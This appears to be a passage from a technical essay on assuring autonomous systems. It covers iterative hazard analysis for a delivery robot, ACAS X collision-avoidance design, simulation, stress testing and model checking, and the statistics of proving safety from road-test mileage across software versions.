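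The team can also estimate how likely it is to meet a new kind of surprise. Suppose that 200 trial crossings produced nine kinds of surprise, four of which happened only once. Using the standard Good-Turing estimate, the team divides the number of kinds seen once by the number of crossings. This gives a 4/200, or 2%, chance that the next crossing will bring a new kind. At that rate, a fleet that makes 1,000 crossings a day would at first have about 20 a day with a kind of surprise not seen in the trials. That is far too many for a release but may be acceptable for a baseline, since verification and validation are still to come. The estimate depends on the trial crossings being a fair sample of real ones, which they seldom are, because good testers seek out difficult situations.

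Running out of money or time is a reason to stop prototyping, but it doesn't justify freezing the specification while severe questions remain open. The company could instead narrow the operational domain until those questions no longer arise, for example by delivering only within blocks where the robot never has to cross a road. If the remaining business is too small to be worth having, the prototyping was still useful because the company found this out early.

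A baseline can also turn out to be wrong, so the team should freeze the list of assumptions along with the specification and state which findings would reopen the baseline. A false assumption about how people use ramps would reopen it and send the team back to the hazard analysis through the ordinary change procedure, but a coding error found during verification would not.

### What a prototype supports in the safety case

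A single run can disprove a general claim, as the one on the mock ramp did for the claim that stopping is always safe. The run also gives a reason for the new requirement, so a later engineer can look up why the robot waits a metre back from the ramp. It is also some evidence that the team searched for hazards beyond its first list, which the confidence argument in SACE calls for.

The same run can't support a claim about how often the finished robot will fail, because the team ran few trials, chose the situations itself, and used hardware and software that the product won't contain. Some results still apply to the product. The gap beside the robot depends only on the widths of the robot and the ramp, so that measurement stays valid until one of the widths changes. But the old chassis's stopping distance isn't a reliable guide to a heavier robot's. For each result they cite, engineers should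 record which features of the prototype it depends on and whether the product shares them.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) divides a safety case into arguments about requirements, design and operation, and finds difficulties with all three when the system is autonomous. Engineers may struggle to state requirements that they can show the system meets, to support the design argument with enough confidence, and to explain who manages the protective measures when there is no operator. Prototypes help most with the requirements, but they also help with operation if the team includes the remote staff in the trials and measures their response times.

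*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes that engineers develop the safety argument alongside the system and revisit it at every major iteration. The paper builds on Kelly's stages of maturity for safety arguments, but describes the V-model he used to illustrate them as too limited for very complex systems. It contrasts analysis during the concept phase with the expectation that developers can establish safety simply by testing more at the end. In the delivery robot's first argument, most claims would lack evidence. That would make it a poor safety case but a useful plan, because each unsupported claim is something the next prototype could test.

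### Published versions and the evidence for them

Most published versions of the loop are proposals with a worked example. *An Agile Approach to Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* (Kaiser, Soden and colleagues, 2025) presents the most complete recent version. Engineers describe the system in SysML v2, a standard language for building connected models of a system's parts, functions and requirements. They base the safety analysis on these models and simulate driving scenarios to get early feedback, then repeat the process at each level of detail. Software assembles the results into a safety case, shown as a diagram of claims and evidence.

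The connections between the models also help engineers see what a change affects. Suppose the delivery company lowers its robot's top speed from 1.2 to 0.8 metres per second, perhaps to reduce injuries on the pavement. The robot now needs 15 seconds to cross the road instead of 10. If the model links top speed to crossing time and crossing time to the rule about the light, an engineer can follow the links and see that the rule needs review, whereas with separate documents someone would have to remember the connection.

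Kaiser and colleagues demonstrate the process on a highway pilot, a system that drives a car on motorways. In *Agile Model-Based Development and Safety Assessment for Light UAVs* (2025), Kaiser, Diefenbach and colleagues apply a similar approach to small drones and aim to make it easy enough for small companies to use. The drone paper gives more detail on validation through simulation and on "degradation cascades", the planned steps by which a system falls back to simpler operation. These examples show that a team can carry out the process. To show that it works better than documents and spreadsheets, someone would have to give the same system to two teams, one using each method, and compare how many hazards each found and how long each took.

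SafeScrum, developed by researchers in Norway, adapts agile software development to IEC 61508. It is based on Scrum, a popular method in which a team works in short sprints and chooses tasks from a prioritised list. SafeScrum adds a separate list of safety requirements, which the team traces through to the code and tests. The hazard analysis of the whole system, the choice of integrity levels and the final validation stay outside the sprints. This should reassure assessors, because the documents they expect still exist. But the sprints mainly improve the software. If the system-level analysis had missed the kerb ramp, the team could complete every sprint successfully and still build a robot that blocks it.

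Some evidence suggests that practitioners also want hazard analysis inside the loop. Doss and Kelly surveyed 31 people, of whom 87% had worked on safety-critical systems and 77% had used a broad range of agile methods. The respondents strongly supported an iterative approach to safety requirements, hazard analysis and safety cases, and half reported that the hazard analysis at the start of a project did not always identify safety problems. The survey was small, measured opinions, and probably drew people who already liked agile methods. But the finding about early hazard analysis comes from respondents' experience on projects, and it agrees with the HSE incidents, in which specification was the most common primary cause.

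The broadest literature review, by Nouri and colleagues, covers DevOps, in which the people who develop software and the people who run it work closely together so that data from use quickly lead to new releases. They use the name DevSafeOps for DevOps that includes the safety activities in every cycle. They searched three research databases and Google Scholar for work on DevOps and the safety of driverless cars, and accepted reports that had not been peer reviewed. The earliest publication dates from 2015. They grouped the difficulties they found into 11 clusters, based on the safety activities affected, and matched these with proposed solutions.

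The review matches a solution to a challenge only where the original publication did so. A match therefore shows that somebody proposed the solution for that challenge, not that it worked. The first author selected the studies, and the second checked all the included studies but only a sample of the excluded ones. Nouri and colleagues conclude that several problems are still open. *Accelerating the Design Phase* (Nouri, 2024), a thesis that includes an earlier version of the review, finds that researchers have paid too little attention to quickly updating the results of the design phase, including the requirements and the safety analysis. This is the part of the process that matters most for the prototyping loop.

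Taken together, this evidence is reasonable support for repeating hazard analysis as a design develops, but it is not enough to estimate how many specification errors a team would catch by building prototypes, or how many iterations it would need.

### How the loop goes wrong

A prototype that works well may end up as the product. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes, warns that developers of autonomous vehicles may concentrate on functionality first and add assurance and security step by step, which makes the safety case particularly hard. A safety case for the delivery robot would be hard to make because its program, written for one afternoon on a ramp, has no requirements or independent review behind it, and only its programmer knows why the robot waits where it does. But if investors like the demonstration,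 the engineers will have to justify spending six months rewriting the program.

The notes recommend analysing hazards during development, including those that an attacker could cause, and addressing security at every stage of innovation. This gives the safety case something to build on even if the prototype is kept. A blunter remedy is to build prototypes that nobody could sell, such as a cardboard box on a trolley, and to write the product's code from the baseline. This works less well for learned components. A team may throw away the prototype's software but keep its recordings as training data, and a camera mounted at the wrong height on the prototype will then affect what the product learns.

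Car companies had a similar problem before autonomy. Mohan, Törngren and Behere (2017), in *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving*, write that carmakers traditionally worked upwards from components through repeated improvement, whereas ISO 26262 prescribes working downwards from safety goals. In practice, most designers reuse proven subsystems and change as little as they can. The people who first designed those subsystems assumed there would be a driver, sometimes in ways that are easy to miss. For example, a red warning lamp usually means that the driver must stop immediately, so it provides no protection in a car without a driver.

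Mohan and colleagues look for such assumptions in the list of faults that a subsystem can detect, which manufacturers already keep for repairs. An expert on the subsystem uses ten heuristics to find where the design relies on a driver, then records what the automated system would need if there were no driver. For instance, if nobody will press the brake pedal, the software needs an electronic way to request braking. Mohan and colleagues tried this on the service brakes at the truck maker Scania and found that it produced useful requirements from existing documents. They tested only one subsystem at one company, but the method takes little work and can expose a false assumption before anyone builds a prototype.

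Another common failure is to fix only the cases that people have seen. Hollander describes how a team finds a bug and then adds a requirement that it should not happen again. For the delivery robot, this might be a rule against stopping on kerb ramps, which would not keep the next robot from stopping across a doorway. He recommends generalising from each case. In his example, he moves from the stationary robot to a driverless car that stays parked as a tsunami approaches, because both involve the mistaken idea that a machine doing nothing must be safe.

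He also recommends combining many kinds of difficulty in one test, even if each is tested only shallowly, and looking for the events that come before an accident as well as the accident itself. For the delivery robot, testers could combine narrow pavements, rain, crowds and a lost connection to the remote staff. They could count how often people had to change direction because of the robot, which would happen far more often than a complete blockage. To check whether a fix generalises, the team could hold back some situations, as developers do with test data for learned components, and try the revised robot on those.

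Generalising can go too far. A rule that the robot must never stop where somebody might want to pass would leave it nowhere to stop on most pavements. Alexander and colleagues, writing for the working group on autonomous systems, expect that people in a new field will find specific cases easiest to solve and will be able to generalise only after solving many of them. This fits the loop quite well, because the team can write the narrow rule first, list the places where the same problem could occur, and wait for evidence from a few of them before writing a broader one.

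The most serious practical problem is that safety analysis falls behind releases. Suppose developers produce a new version every two weeks and the safety team needs three weeks to analyse each one. After a year there are 26 versions, and the team has finished 17. Someone then has to delay releases or let unanalysed software onto the street. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* identifies rapid updates as a challenge for review and sign-off, and Nouri accepts that the necessary safety work inevitably slows development somewhat.

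Nouri and colleagues reply that DevOps means improving on an organisation's own earlier pace, not reaching a particular speed, and that safety-related work can speed up only within the limits safety sets. This answers the objection in principle, but it depends on managers accepting those limits when a competitor is about to launch. The review cites an aircraft manufacturer that put speed and competitiveness ahead of thorough safety processes while modifying an existing model. People died, and authorities grounded the aircraft worldwide.

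Analysis can also become faster. Nouri's thesis adapts STPA so that several companies can share the work on one vehicle, and tests a prototype that uses a large language model to draft the hazard analysis and safety requirements. The experiments date from 2024, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. Even a better model would still start from a human-written description of the robot and its surroundings. If that description omits ramps, the analysis may omit them too, and reviewers with two weeks per release will have little time to notice.

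The remaining option is to analyse only what has changed, but published advice on this conflicts. Kaiser and colleagues would trace a change along the links in the model to find the parts it affects. Hollander would fully verify every new version and every new operational domain, because specification errors often appear in improved versions of a system that worked. His example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded after its developers reused software from an earlier, slower rocket. Tracing finds an affected part only if the model links it to the change. If the delivery company's model connects the waiting rule to collisions but not to the width of ramps, tracing the change to a route with narrower ramps will not flag any part of the safety case. A team could use the links to decide what to analyse first and still repeat a fixed set of trials on every version, including one with a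 wheelchair on a ramp.

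## Safety evidence from models and simulation

A company that releases a new version of its robot every two weeks can't repeat months of street trials for each one, and before the first prototype it has no robot to test. Much of the safety evidence therefore has to come from models. Engineers describe the system and its surroundings in a form a computer can process, then simulate what happens or analyse the description mathematically.

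| Method | Inputs | Procedure | Output | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario simulation | Models of the system and its surroundings, and a definition of harm | Run many situations and count the outcomes | Estimated rates of harm and of nuisance | The model can't produce situations that its authors left out |
| Adaptive stress testing | A simulator, and a probability for each chance event in it | A learning algorithm steers the chance events towards a failure | Likely failures, step by step | Finding no failure proves little |
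| Model checking | A simplified model, and properties written in logic | Software examines every state the model can reach | A proof, a probability or a counterexample | The simplifications or the properties may be wrong |

Engineers have applied all three to aircraft collision avoidance. Large airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) since the 1990s, and in 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration began formal research on a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). Both systems track nearby aircraft and, in about the last minute before a possible collision, tell the pilot to climb, descend or level off. ACAS X is less autonomous on an airliner than a robotaxi is, because the pilot flies the manoeuvre, but it selects the manoeuvre itself and has versions for unmanned aircraft.

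### How ACAS X chooses an instruction

TCAS follows hand-written rules. It projects both aircraft along straight lines, assumes the pilot takes five seconds to respond, and picks the gentlest instruction that would keep the aircraft far enough apart. Many more rules deal with sensor errors and awkward cases, and changing one can affect the others in ways that are hard to predict. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that one update took nearly six years even though it made only a few changes.

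ACAS X uses a table of numbers instead. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory produce it. The table covers up to ten million situations, which differ in the aircraft's relative altitude, how fast each is climbing or descending, the last instruction and the time left before they are horizontally close. For each situation, it lists the expected penalty for every instruction the system could give, including none. Once a second, ACAS X estimates its situation, looks up the penalties and chooses the option with the lowest.

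Nobody fills in these costs by hand. The developers supply a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and pilots respond, and a cost function, which sets a penalty for each kind of bad outcome. Suppose a near-collision costs 1,000 and an alert costs 10. In one situation near the end of an encounter, the model gives a 2% chance of a near-collision if the system stays silent and a 0.5% chance if it tells the pilot to climb. The expected costs are

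silence: 0.02 × 1,000 = 20

climb: 10 + 0.005 × 1,000 = 15.

Climbing has the lower penalty, so the computer assigns this situation a penalty of 15. It then evaluates the situations one second earlier, using 15 as the penalty for ending up here, and continues back to the start of the encounter. This procedure, called dynamic programming, took about ten minutes on a desktop computer in 2012.

If the developers raise the cost of an alert to 20, climbing costs 25 and the system stays silent. The cost function is therefore a numerical specification. With the first pair of costs, the developers accept up to 100 alerts to prevent one near-collision. They need some penalty for alerts because the safest table would otherwise alert constantly, a point the Flight Safety Foundation quotes from a discussion of the design. Pilots would soon learn to ignore such a system.

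### What simulation revealed

The engineers needed realistic encounters to test a table, so they built an encounter model from nine months of radar recordings covering much of the continental United States. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the two statistical networks that such models often contain. The first draws starting positions and speeds, preserving the correlations between them (higher aircraft tend to fly faster, for example). The second moves the aircraft forward one step at a time.

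The engineers generate millions of encounters and count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. They divide the probability of a near-collision with the system by the probability without it to get the risk ratio. A ratio of 5% means the system removes 19 of every 20 near-collisions.

Estimating the probability of a very rare event by direct simulation takes too many runs. If one aircraft encounter in a billion ends in a near-collision, engineers have to simulate billions of encounters to get a usable estimate. With importance sampling, they make dangerous encounters more common in the simulation and correct for this afterwards. Suppose the other aircraft turns suddenly in one encounter in 10,000. The engineers can include the turn in half of the simulated encounters and count each near-collision among those as 0.0001 / 0.5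 = 0.0002 of one.

The two Lincoln Laboratory publications give these results.

| | Kochenderfer and colleagues | Holland and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS risk ratio | 8.96% | 3.60% |
| ACAS X risk ratio | 4.80% | 1.48% |
| Reduction in collision risk | About 46% | 59% |
| Reduction in alerts | 40% | 50% or 59% |

(Holland and colleagues give the reduction in alerts as 59% in their summary and 50% in the main text.)

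The figures for TCAS differ by a factor of 2.5. Katz and colleagues cite earlier estimates that TCAS cuts the risk by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of about 12.5%) if one aircraft has it, and about 62 (1.6%) if both have it and both pilots follow its instructions. A risk ratio depends heavily on what the simulation assumes about equipment and pilots, so a safety case should state those assumptions with any value it uses. The comparison between the two systems is more reliable because both were tested on the same simulated encounters.

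The risk ratio also does not separate near-collisions that the system failed to prevent from those it caused. For ACAS X in 2013, near-collisions that would not have happened without the system accounted for 0.81 of the 1.48 percentage points, more than half of the remaining risk. TCAS caused twice as many of these near-collisions.

Simulation was most useful for finding mistakes in the cost function. Over fifteen months, Holland and colleagues produced nine versions of the table by changing the costs, recomputing the table and simulating again. All nine had much lower risk ratios than TCAS, but the first version reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS did, telling the pilot to climb and then to descend, or the reverse. In one encounter it did this ten times in 21 seconds.

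The computer had produced the best table for the penalties it was given, but those penalties did not reflect how badly a pilot copes with contradictory orders. The team raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further one infinite. The final version reversed its orders about two-thirds less often than TCAS. The first version already had an acceptable risk ratio, so that measure alone would not have shown the need for these changes.

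ACAS X also produced unexpected results because its model of the surroundings was incomplete. In the 2012 simulations, it issued 2,783 more instructions than TCAS to aircraft approaching parallel runways, an increase of more than a third. The developers had left these approaches out of the model because they are dangerous only when somebody makes a mistake. Aircraft on parallel approaches fly close together on purpose, but the table was computed without that information, so ACAS X treated them as threats. The developers later made a separate table for parallel approaches.

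The reduction in alerts may be somewhat overstated. To measure it, the engineers replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters from busy US airspace, but TCAS had issued an alert in all of them. The sample therefore excluded any encounters where ACAS X would alert and TCAS would not.

Simulation can also help before there is a design to tune. In *Hazards in Advising Autonomy*, Downes and Chung propose adding it to the hazard analysis of an unmanned aircraft that must stay 500 feet horizontally from other aircraft. In their scenario, the pilot of a light aircraft, unaware of the drone, heads for the same landmark at the same altitude. Analysts first use HAZOP guide words and STPA to list how the order to manoeuvre could go wrong, such as by coming late or not at all. A model of the aircraft's motion then predicts which of these errors would bring the two aircraft too close together. Finally,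 the analysts use a Bayesian network, a diagram that connects causes and effects through probabilities, to work back from a bad outcome to the design flaws most likely to explain it.

The analysts can use the motion model to replace a vague guide word with a number. If the two aircraft approach head-on at 100 and 120 knots, each second of delay reduces their separation by about 370 feet, so the analysts can calculate how much delay is too much. Downes and Chung call their scenario a "toy problem". Their model also considers only horizontal separation, so it can't show whether the drone could escape by descending.

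### Searching for likely failures

Most randomly generated encounters are uneventful, so adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to search for failures. The algorithm controls the simulator's chance events, such as sensor noise and the pilot's delay, and looks for combinations that end in failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the set-up for ACAS X with two or three aircraft. The simulator is too complicated for the algorithm to control every detail, so the algorithm chooses the seeds for the simulator's random numbers.

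The algorithm also needs a score, because otherwise it would find absurd failures, such as an encounter in which every sensor breaks at once. At each step, it earns the logarithm of that step's probability. If the run ends without a near-collision, it receives an infinite penalty. It therefore looks for a run that ends in a near-collision and has the highest possible value of

Σ log P(next state | current state).

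Suppose the search finds two failures. In the first, the pilot responds unusually late (once in 100 encounters) and the other aircraft unexpectedly levels off (once in 1,000). If these events are independent, the score is ln(1/100) + ln(1/1,000) ≈ −11.5. The second failure requires three independent sensor errors, each with a probability of one in 1,000, and scores about −20.7. The search ranks the first failure higher because it is 10,000 times as likely.

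Engineers then have to interpret the failure. If ACAS X could have prevented the collision by alerting two seconds earlier, they may need to change its cost function. If the failure happens only when the pilot ignores the first instruction, they have to decide whether the specification should require the system to handle that case. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that researchers ran this kind of search on ACAS X prototypes during development, early enough for the developers to act on the results.

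The search depends on how failure is defined. If ACAS X reversed its instructions ten times and the aircraft still passed 600 feet apart, the algorithm would count the run as harmless. Its ranking of failures depends on probabilities that people chose, so if late responses are ten times as common as the model assumes, the wrong failure may rank first. A search that finds no failures may also have missed the scenarios that cause them. Adaptive stress testing is therefore better evidence that a problem exists than that the system is safe.

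### Checking every state of a model

A model checker examines every state that its model can reach, which is practical only if the model is fairly simple. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates model checking on a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. A safety controller checks commands before they reach the motors. It slows the robot when radiation reaches a warning level, and at a critical level it stops the robot and ignores all commands until someone retrieves it. The mission also ends if the battery falls below a threshold.

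The researchers describe the robot in RoboChart, a language for modelling robots as diagrams of states and the transitions between them. A program called FDR4 then checks whether the model has the properties they want, for example that each radiation reading leads to the correct speed command. In one check of all 209 states of the safety controller, it confirmed that the controller could never get stuck. When a property fails, FDR4 returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that violates the property.

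A second program, PRISM, handles probabilities. In its model, each move carries a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone, and the robot has a 2% chance of finding critical radiation at each new point. A patrol takes four moves. If a critical reading always stops the robot before its next move, the chance of completing the patrol is

0.99⁴ × 0.98³ ≈ 90%.

The second exponent is 3 because a critical reading after the fourth move comes too late to interrupt the patrol. The chance of entering a forbidden zone is about 3.8%, or 7.5% if the chance per move is 2%. Abeywickrama and colleagues give no data to support these probabilities, so the results illustrate the method but don't show how safe a real robot would be.

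In the same model, the robot starts with a full battery and uses 20 percentage points per move at normal speed, so it finishes an uneventful patrol with 20% left, below the 30% safety threshold. The patrol still counts as a success because the model checks the battery before each move but not after the last one. The engineers would have to decide what the threshold is for before choosing a bigger battery or a lower threshold. If it is meant to reserve enough charge for the robot to drive back to its charger, every uneventful patrol at normal speed violates it.

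People can also write the properties incorrectly. One property in the PRISM model is meant to guarantee that the robot always slows down when radiation is at warning level, but its formula requires that, with certainty, the robot will at some point be in slow mode while radiation is at that level. A patrol that meets no radiation would violate this property, while a patrol on which the robot responded to the first warning and ignored the second would satisfy it. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) notes that turning requirements into formal properties takes experts in formal methods. Mistakes like this are easy to miss, which is a good reason to have a second expert check the properties.

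Proving that a system has a property does not show that the property is a good idea. FDR4 can check that the robot stays put after a critical reading and that no operator can move it, but someone may then have to fetch it from the most radioactive spot on its route. In one passage, Abeywickrama and colleagues describe the response to high radiation as "immediate withdrawal", but in their model the robot halts in place. Only people who know the store can decide whether withdrawing or halting is safer.

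Researchers have also applied several formal methods to collision avoidance. According to Katz and colleagues, neural networks that compress the ACAS X table were among the first subjects of neural network verification. For example, a verifier can check that the network always sends its own aircraft upwards when both aircraft are flying level and the other is below.

When a check like this fails, the fault may lie in the rule being checked or in the model, rather than in the table. Kochenderfer and colleagues plot the best instructions for a highly simplified version of the problem. If an aircraft is climbing quickly and is just below another, the best instruction can be to keep climbing, because there is no time left to pass underneath. This is a counterexample to the rule "never climb towards an aircraft above", and an engineer who wrote that rule should change it. The simplified system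 also gives no alert in the last five seconds, because its simulated pilot always takes exactly five seconds to respond. A rule that requires an alert whenever a collision is imminent would fail here, but in this case the model should change, because some real pilots respond faster. The full ACAS X model allows for a wide range of delays.

### When the model shares its authors' mistakes

The main objection to this evidence is that the same people often write the specification and the model. If they forget that robots block kerb ramps, they will probably build a simulated street without wheelchair users. The robot will then pass every test, and the large number of tests will make the result look convincing.

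Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer explain in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that earlier optimised collision avoidance logic assumed every pilot responded to every alert in the same predictable way, and that safety could suffer when real pilots behaved differently. TCAS made a similar assumption. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, it told one crew to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They descended and hit an aircraft whose crew was obeying TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting that the first crew had not complied and telling the second crew to climb, but its logic didn't allow that reversal. Simulations that assumed pilots always obeyed would not have revealed this problem, however many were run.

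One way to check a simulator is to compare it with reality. Aviation is well placed to do this because TCAS and ACAS X broadcast every instruction they issue, so researchers can collect the broadcasts and study what happened. During development, the ACAS X team also flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests. They used the data to correct and validate their simulation tools, and found several performance problems.

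But the scripts had to keep the aircraft safely apart at all times, so the flights tested the simulator only on safe encounters, while the risk ratio depends on nearly fatal ones. The validation still has value because much of the simulator (the sensors, the tracking, the timing of alerts) works the same way in both kinds of encounter. Engineers have to argue separately that the simulator is accurate at close range.

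ACAS X had already been through years of simulation and scripted flights when regular airline pilots flew with it across the United States for nine months. Those flights revealed further problems, and the developers had to change the logic for its early traffic warnings and adjust the tracking software.

Developers can also use a model that someone else built. Holland and colleagues checked safety on a European encounter model as well as the American one, and Katz and colleagues report that other groups often evaluate a new system independently before the standards committees approve it. A second model helps less if it draws on the same sources as the first. Some gliders and ultralights carry no transponder, the radio device through which aircraft identify themselves, so two models built only from transponder data would both leave them out. New kinds of aircraft may have no recordings at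 all, so modellers have to rely on expert judgement, and experts on different teams may well make the same judgements.

The best approach is to combine methods that have different weaknesses. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous environments, recommends corroborative verification, in which engineers use formal proof, simulation and physical tests on the same system and compare the results. Formal proof is precise but often needs an abstract model. Physical tests are realistic but can't cover everything, and simulation falls between the two.

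Suppose engineers prove that an office delivery robot always slows down in time if it recognises a blind corner from 1.44 metres away. They assume that the robot can slow by 0.5 metres per second every second, but in a physical test on a polished floor it slows by only 0.4. On that floor the robot needs about 1.67 metres, so the proof doesn't apply there. The engineers put the measured braking into the simulator to find out which corners are now dangerous, and they might then test the robot at the worst of them. Because they used the methods together instead of reporting on each separately, the physical test corrected an assumption in the proof and the simulation showed where to test next.

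The white paper also recommends checks while the system runs, to help close the "reality gap" between the environment designers assumed and the one the system encounters. For example, the delivery robot could measure its own braking and slow down whenever the braking is weaker than assumed.

Realistic simulators are harder to build for cars than for aircraft. Because a near mid-air collision depends only on the distance between two aircraft, the ACAS X simulator can treat each one as a moving point. A driverless car has to recognise people from camera images and laser measurements, so its simulator must reproduce what the sensors would detect. The Cruise car, for example, dragged the pedestrian after its software got her position wrong. In a simulator that gave the software her true position, the car would have stayed still, and engineers could have concluded that the design was safe.

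### Rebuilding the argument after a change

Simulations and proofs go out of date when the design changes. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose to address this with a continuous assurance framework that covers design, operation and later modification. They use the inspection robot as their example.

A tool exists for the design phase. When an engineer saves a change to the list of PRISM properties, the tool reruns the checks and redraws the safety argument, with one claim for each property and the result attached. Engineers label the claims that depend on assumptions about the robot's surroundings. During operation, software would monitor those assumptions and reopen a claim if an assumption behind it failed. After a modification, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and use estimates of cost and importance to decide which evidence to renew first.

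The operation and modification phases are still plans, and in the design phase people add the labels and link the RoboChart results by hand. The tool updates the safety argument only when someone saves the properties file, so if an engineer changed the chance of entering a forbidden zone from 1% to 2% in the model alone, the argument would keep showing the old result.

The tool spares engineers the tedious, error-prone work of copying results into the safety case by hand. But the argument it generates covers only whether the robot satisfies the listed properties. Someone still has to argue that those properties are enough to make the robot safe.

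## What evidence survives a change of design

Engineers can rerun simulations and proofs overnight when a design changes, but road tests take as long the second time as the first. Strictly, road test results apply only to the version tested. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that under IEC 61508, past operation counts as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They consider it reasonable to object that this is too strict. Small changes seldom make a system much less reliable, so the old record is still relevant, though it is hard to work out how relevant.

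### How long a failure-free test must be

Suppose a car causes r deaths per mile on average, with the same risk in every mile. The chance that it drives t miles without a death is e^(−rt). Engineers who want confidence C that the true rate is below r need a test so long that a car with a rate of exactly r would pass it with a probability of only 1 − C:

e^(−rt) = 1 − C, so t = −ln(1 − C) / r.

For 95% confidence, the test must cover about three times the target average distance between failures, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. Confidence here means that a car that misses the target would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, which is different from the probability that the car is safe.

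Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give the figures. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car does at least as well takes

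t = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. Good cars can easily fail this test. A car twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of covering the distance without a death, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. If one death occurs, the same formula extended to allow for it requires about 435 million miles.

A fleet that drives 10 million miles a month would need more than two years to complete the test. If the company also releases new software every month, no version drives more than 10 million miles, so none completes it. That distance gives only 10% confidence that a version's death rate is below the human rate. At 95% confidence, the best claim it supports is fewer than 30 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit about 27 times the human rate.

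Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues. Even if a single version had driven all those miles without a death, the miles would have given only about 20% confidence. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of learned components, still calls it impractical to demonstrate safety against rare catastrophic events by mileage alone.

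The formula requires much less testing for systems with modest targets. If a farm robot is allowed one failure in 1,000 miles, about 3,000 miles without a failure are enough, and its developers could repeat the test for every major release.

### Pooling versions or analysing the change

The simplest remedy is to add up the miles of all versions. After 28 monthly releases, the fleet has driven 280 million miles and nominally passes the test. This assumes that no release made the car more dangerous. Suppose the first 27 versions were excellent and the latest is ten times as dangerous as a human driver. That version still has about a one-in-three chance of getting through its first month without a death, in which case the pooled record would still show no deaths.

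A safety decision always concerns the latest version of the software, and a steady trend of improvement doesn't show that this version is safe. Reliability can improve over many updates even though some of them make it worse. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied reliability growth models, which extrapolate a falling failure rate, to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements (occasions when a human driver takes over), during which Waymo kept updating its software. In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a car is safe.

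Crash comparisons have the same weakness if they divide a fleet's crashes by its total mileage, because the result averages over software versions. To separate the versions, the company has to log which one made each decision. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes such a log for a safety monitor that either allows or overrides the car's planned move. An analyst can select a single slice of the log, such as software version 5.2 in a city on a dry day at 10 to 15 metres per second. In the paper's invented example, this slice contains 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers.

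The kind of failure matters as well as the version. Salako and Muhammad show that if a log records only that the monitor failed, an analyst can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even when making cautious assumptions about the missing detail. But dividing the data further leaves fewer miles in each group, which makes the original problem worse.

Change impact analysis is more selective than pooling, because engineers renew the evidence only for the parts that a change can affect. They can probably trace all the effects of a new brake pad. For a retrained neural network, there may be no short list of affected situations, because retraining can alter responses that nobody meant to change.

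Zhao and colleagues point out that a separate safety monitor's success depends on the errors it has to catch. A company therefore can't assume that an unchanged monitor will perform as well after the network is retrained. Suppose the old network made 100 dangerous errors in a given distance, mostly at low speed, and the monitor caught 99 of them. The retrained network makes only 50 in the same distance, but mostly at high speed, where the monitor is less effective, and the monitor catches 40 of them. The number of missed errors rises from one to ten, even though the network makes half as many.

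### Frequent events as a stand-in for deaths

Engineers can also count more frequent events, such as minor-injury crashes. If human drivers had one such crash per million miles (an invented figure), 3 million miles without one would show with 95% confidence that the car has a lower rate. The fleet covers that distance in nine days, well within the life of one version.

To draw conclusions about deaths, however, the engineers must assume that the ratio of minor crashes to deaths is the same for the car as for human drivers, and that it stays the same from version to version. A release could prevent many low-speed bumps while introducing a rare failure to recognise a lorry across the road. Cruise estimated that its collision-response fault would lead to one dangerous crash every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a version that drives 10 million miles has a 10% to 63% chance of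 revealing the fault at least once, and counting minor crashes would help little in finding it.

Disengagements are a poor substitute too. Zhao and colleagues note that test drivers sometimes take over when there is no danger and miss dangers that happen to pass without harm. As the car improves, drivers may trust it more and watch less closely, which can also lower the count. A company judged by the count has a reason to reduce interventions rather than risk. Near misses still help to find faults and to show that a system is far from its target, but it is much harder to use them to show that a system has reached it.

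### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a car before it drives on public roads. With Bayesian inference, they can express this knowledge as a probability for each possible failure rate and update the probabilities as the car drives. But they have to specify a whole curve of probabilities, and when the test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on parts of that curve that nobody can justify.

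Conservative Bayesian inference, developed largely at City, University of London, avoids this. The assessor makes only a few statements that the evidence can support, such as "I am 90% confident that the car meets its design goal", and then calculates the lowest confidence that any curve consistent with those statements gives.

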